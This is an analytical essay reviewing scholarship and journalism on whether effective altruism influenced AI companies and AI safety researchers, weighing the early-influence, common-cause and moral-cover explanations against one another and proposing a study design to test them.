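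In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's fund for longtermist projects. Many people attracted to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics. They began with blogs and moved on to a small set of books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*.

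EA ideas could plausibly reach the staff of AI companies this way. But researchers who start from a longtermist fund will mostly find people already close to EA, as Open Philanthropy did when it surveyed people it knew. They are less likely to find someone who joined an AI company without ever reading the forums.

The paper opens with a hypothetical undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI and ends up building language models at a technology company. The ideas come before the job, as the early influence hypothesis predicts. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people have followed much the same path. Ethan Perez's story is similar, but in both cases it is unclear what a computer science student would have done without those ideas.

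Ahmed also told Overthink that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. Seeing an AI product seems to have persuaded them when years of forum posts had not.

Interviews can reveal more about individual decisions. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared EA's work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. For AI safety, they drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism, then added 15 more.

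One graduate student in computer science at first rejected EA's arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after "thinking more about population ethics", the branch of philosophy that asks how to value the lives of people who may never exist. He came to give future people's welfare more weight and reconsidered his career. This is the clearest example in the scholarly work of EA-style reasoning changing someone's plans. He gave this explanation afterwards, but it would be odd for a computer scientist to invent a story that gives moral philosophy more credit than his own expertise.

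A computer science professor told the same researchers that he might spend more time on AI safety if he were "a better person", but that he would lose funding and be able to support fewer students. He seems to have accepted part of the moral argument without acting on it. A study that interviewed only AI safety researchers would miss people like him and overstate how often the argument changes careers.

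Safety researchers also work mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They write that EA has heavily influenced safety research, but they measured co-authorship, not belief, and researchers in most specialities write mainly with each other whether or not they share a philosophy.

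### An older family of ideas

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blamed the desire of so many companies to build artificial general intelligence on a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

They trace people and arguments from one movement to the next, starting with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist who led the British Eugenics Society, later popularised the word "transhumanism". The Extropians hoped to improve humanity with technology instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' discussions, and some of the two men's readers later founded, funded or worked for AI companies.

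The theory could help explain why people who fear AI build it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise it as the view that the bundle combines a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse, and that its members respond to the threat by trying to develop the technology first. DeepMind's early history partly fits this account, since its founders had ties to Yudkowsky's institute.

But shared ancestry doesn't show causation. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, and nobody explains a modern chemist's career by a wish to make gold. Overlapping membership is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a bundle of seven movements gives a researcher seven chances to find a connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technologist in Silicon Valley has a 10% chance of some link to each movement, and that the links are independent. The chance of at least one link is

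$$1 - 0.9^{7} \approx 52\%,$$

although the chance of a link to EA is only 10%. Real links overlap a lot, so the true figure for the bundle would be lower, but a founder could easily have a tie to it that made no difference to the company. People in the bundle also want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, while Altman is trying to build it.

Gebru and Torres's genealogy supports a common cause more than EA influence. If transhumanism led to both EA's interest in AI and the AI companies, the companies might exist without EA. Two years earlier, Gebru (2022) made a stronger claim about EA itself in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, writing that it was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems. EA's money and recruits may well have sped up parts of that race. But DeepMind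 was founded before the movement had its name, and the emails about founding OpenAI were about beating Google.

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of "the very first EAs". Amodei's donations and his early attempt to recruit other donors support the claim about him. The claim about the company is harder to defend, because several founders have no tie to EA that can be dated and most employees joined after the label had become a liability. Torres used to think much better of EA, and strongly disagreed when a colleague called it "the devil" in 2019, but came to agree within months. Former sympathisers often know a movement well, but their new view also affects their account of it, as McKinnon argued about people who leave a faith.

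Gleiberman's 2023 working paper covers some of the same history using EA's own writing. Gleiberman found that the movement mostly talked about poverty to the public and new recruits, while core members often wrote to one another about AI and Bostrom's ideas. Gleiberman concludes that the movement was interested in AI from the beginning.

Documents from the time are good evidence of what core members cared about. But many movements explain themselves more simply to newcomers, and Gleiberman's theory is hard to test because it can account for almost any document. An early text about AI would count as evidence of the real agenda, while a text that leaves AI out, such as Amodei's 2010 post about vaccines, could be part of the public message. If Gleiberman is right, EA affected people differently depending on when they joined. Someone who came to EA for malaria nets and ended up in AI safety would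 be a case of early influence, but people who had read Bostrom before EA existed were already concerned about AI when they joined.

The papers by Ahmed and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's introduction argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish. The two papers use different material, but their shared conclusions would be more convincing if scholars friendlier to the industry had also reached them.

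The common cause could also be something as ordinary as popular films. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the EA Forum, doubted that the AI safety movement deserved credit for making people worry about superintelligent machines, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *Terminator* in 1984. Films may explain why the worry comes naturally to so many people, but not why only a few of the millions who saw them went to work on it.

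### Hao on the split at OpenAI

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* draws on interviews and internal documents, so it gets closer to the people involved than a history of ideas can. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that Amodei's group left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilisation.

Hao writes that EA promoted the same brand of AI safety that had been part of OpenAI "from the very beginning". If so, the concern was already at the company, and EA spread it and brought it more money and people. Funding for EA-backed safety research rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The growing community then supplied staff to Anthropic and replaced safety researchers whom OpenAI had lost. Hao says some people came for the money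 and others out of conviction, but doesn't estimate how many of each.

Hao also describes how people who feared AI helped to make OpenAI successful, whatever their reasons for joining. Research on scaling laws, code generation and training models with human feedback all began there as safety projects and later helped the company commercially. Many of these people felt that the company had twisted their work.

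The main weakness of Hao's evidence is that many sources were describing a quarrel between people who had since become commercial rivals, though internal documents from 2020 partly make up for this. It would also help to know how much the safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI that year cared about EA. If they cared as much as those who left, EA would be a poor explanation for the departures. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), draws on interviews with Altman, his family and his colleagues. They can describe what happened, but they can only guess what he would have done without the effective altruists he met.

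### EA as moral cover

Some critics doubt that EA influenced the industry's leaders much. They think it gives leaders a respectable reason for what they would have done anyway for money or power. Leaders might use that reason cynically, or they might come to believe it, which would be post hoc rationalisation.

Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, offers two main examples. Bankman-Fried used EA to justify a fraudulent business, and Anthropic warned investors that its technology might be catastrophic while selling them shares in it. But Scharpf also mentions Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This counts against the argument, since a company that only wanted to look good while making money would probably have avoided that fight.

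Scharpf, an economist, adds that EA repackaged the work of development economists, who were running experiments on aid programmes years before the movement existed. This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but EA could change someone's career as easily with borrowed ideas as with original ones.

Stock better explains why EA would make good cover, arguing that utilitarians can often convince themselves that whatever suits them is good for everybody. Critics say that effective altruists have defended mansions and expensive vegan restaurants as ways of attracting rich donors.

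A calculation that MacAskill published in 2013 shows how much room there is for this. He estimated that a graduate could do forty times as much good by getting rich and donating as by working for a charity. *Gods and Demons* lists the assumptions. The donor pays for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and half of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway:

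$$\frac{2 \times 10}{1 - 0.5} = 40.$$

Now suppose that the donor can pay for only half a worker, at an equally effective charity, and that only a tenth of the graduate's own work would have happened anyway:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{1 - 0.1} \approx 0.56.$$

The charity job is now the better choice. A graduate who already wants to work on Wall Street can pick assumptions that favor a job there, perhaps without noticing.

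Taillandier and colleagues similarly found that EA's criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness leave much room for personal preference and intuition. But that doesn't show people usually abuse the criteria. Karnofsky, for instance, used them to reach a conclusion about AI that he had resisted for years.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to EA's moral reasoning and to its focus on individual giving rather than on the institutions that keep people poor. If she is right, people who are already rich can adopt EA without asking how they became rich, which would make it especially attractive to them.

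Other scholars look for moral cover in what the industry's leaders write. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a close reading of an essay in which Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets and then made large predictions of his own. It treats his criticism as a "performance of reasonableness" that makes the predictions more believable. The passage may well have that effect on readers, but it doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere or wrote it for that purpose.

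*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies and investors use uncertain futures and longtermist ethics to justify present sacrifices. One of its examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". But Andreessen was writing about deaths from car crashes and pandemics, not the distant future, and he rejects EA's fears about AI. He made a moral argument for building AI quickly without relying on EA. Companies that only wanted moral cover could have used his argument, which would have been much more popular in Washington by 2026.

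EA writers reply that their philosophy doesn't permit what Bankman-Fried did. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill pointed to passages in EA books against doing harm for the greater good. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky had published an essay about the dangers of trying to maximise anything. These warnings are good evidence against the claim that EA teaches fraud, but they don't show that its followers took them seriously.

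Amodei has defended philanthropy more generally. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that he called it "cynical and nihilistic" for so many wealthy people in technology to consider philanthropy fraudulent or useless. He was criticising other rich people for giving too little, which hardly answers critics who think he benefits from his own large pledge.

Some of EA's critics accept that its followers are sincere. Taillandier and colleagues mention the description of EA as a "secular religion" of Silicon Valley's elites, citing a 2024 essay in which the philosopher Leif Wenar attacked the movement. The description is critical, but it implies sincerity, since people usually believe in their religion. Stock, also a philosopher, thinks that most of the Anthropic employees who have promised to give seem sincere, "or at least pretending to be" when journalists visit.

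Moral cover poorly explains the EA ties of people with early records of giving. Dario Amodei donated $10,000 as a graduate student, before he had a fortune to excuse. Moral cover better explains decisions that leaders made when their company had a lot to lose, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. The same person could have taken up AI safety because of EA and later used EA to excuse what the business needed.

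### Comparing the evidence

| Work | Type of evidence | Hypothesis it best supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Forums, forecasts, research and prizes | Early influence on staff | Whether similar people outside the community chose the same jobs |
| Taillandier and colleagues | Interviews | Early influence on some researchers | Whether people remember their reasons correctly |
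| Gebru and Torres | History of ideas, overlapping membership | Common cause | Whether any link changed a decision |
| Gleiberman | EA's public and internal writing | Common cause | How the ideas affected company founders |
| Hao, in *Gods and Demons* | Interviews and documents | Early influence on staff, with money as a rival explanation | How those who left OpenAI differed from those who stayed |
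| Roytburg and Miller | Co-authorship of papers | None | Why researchers work together |
| Scharpf and Stock | Public conduct and philosophical argument | Rationalisation | Whether sincere people would have acted the same way |

None of these writers followed similar people from before they chose their careers and compared those who encountered EA with those who didn't. 80,000 Hours may have the records for a limited version of such a study, because far more people apply for its advice than get a call. If its staff scored the applications, researchers could compare people who barely qualified for a call with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be very similar in talent and interest in AI, so if more of those who got a call later joined AI companies, the advice was probably the reason.

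If 5% of the people who missed a call joined an AI company and 8% of those who got one did, the study would need roughly 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Everyone in the study would already have found EA, so it would measure the effect of the advice and not of the whole movement. It would also include very few founders.

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 research papers by subject and stated which results would contradict their expectations. Biographers of founders could at least take a similar precaution by writing down what would count for and against EA influence before they read a founder's old emails.
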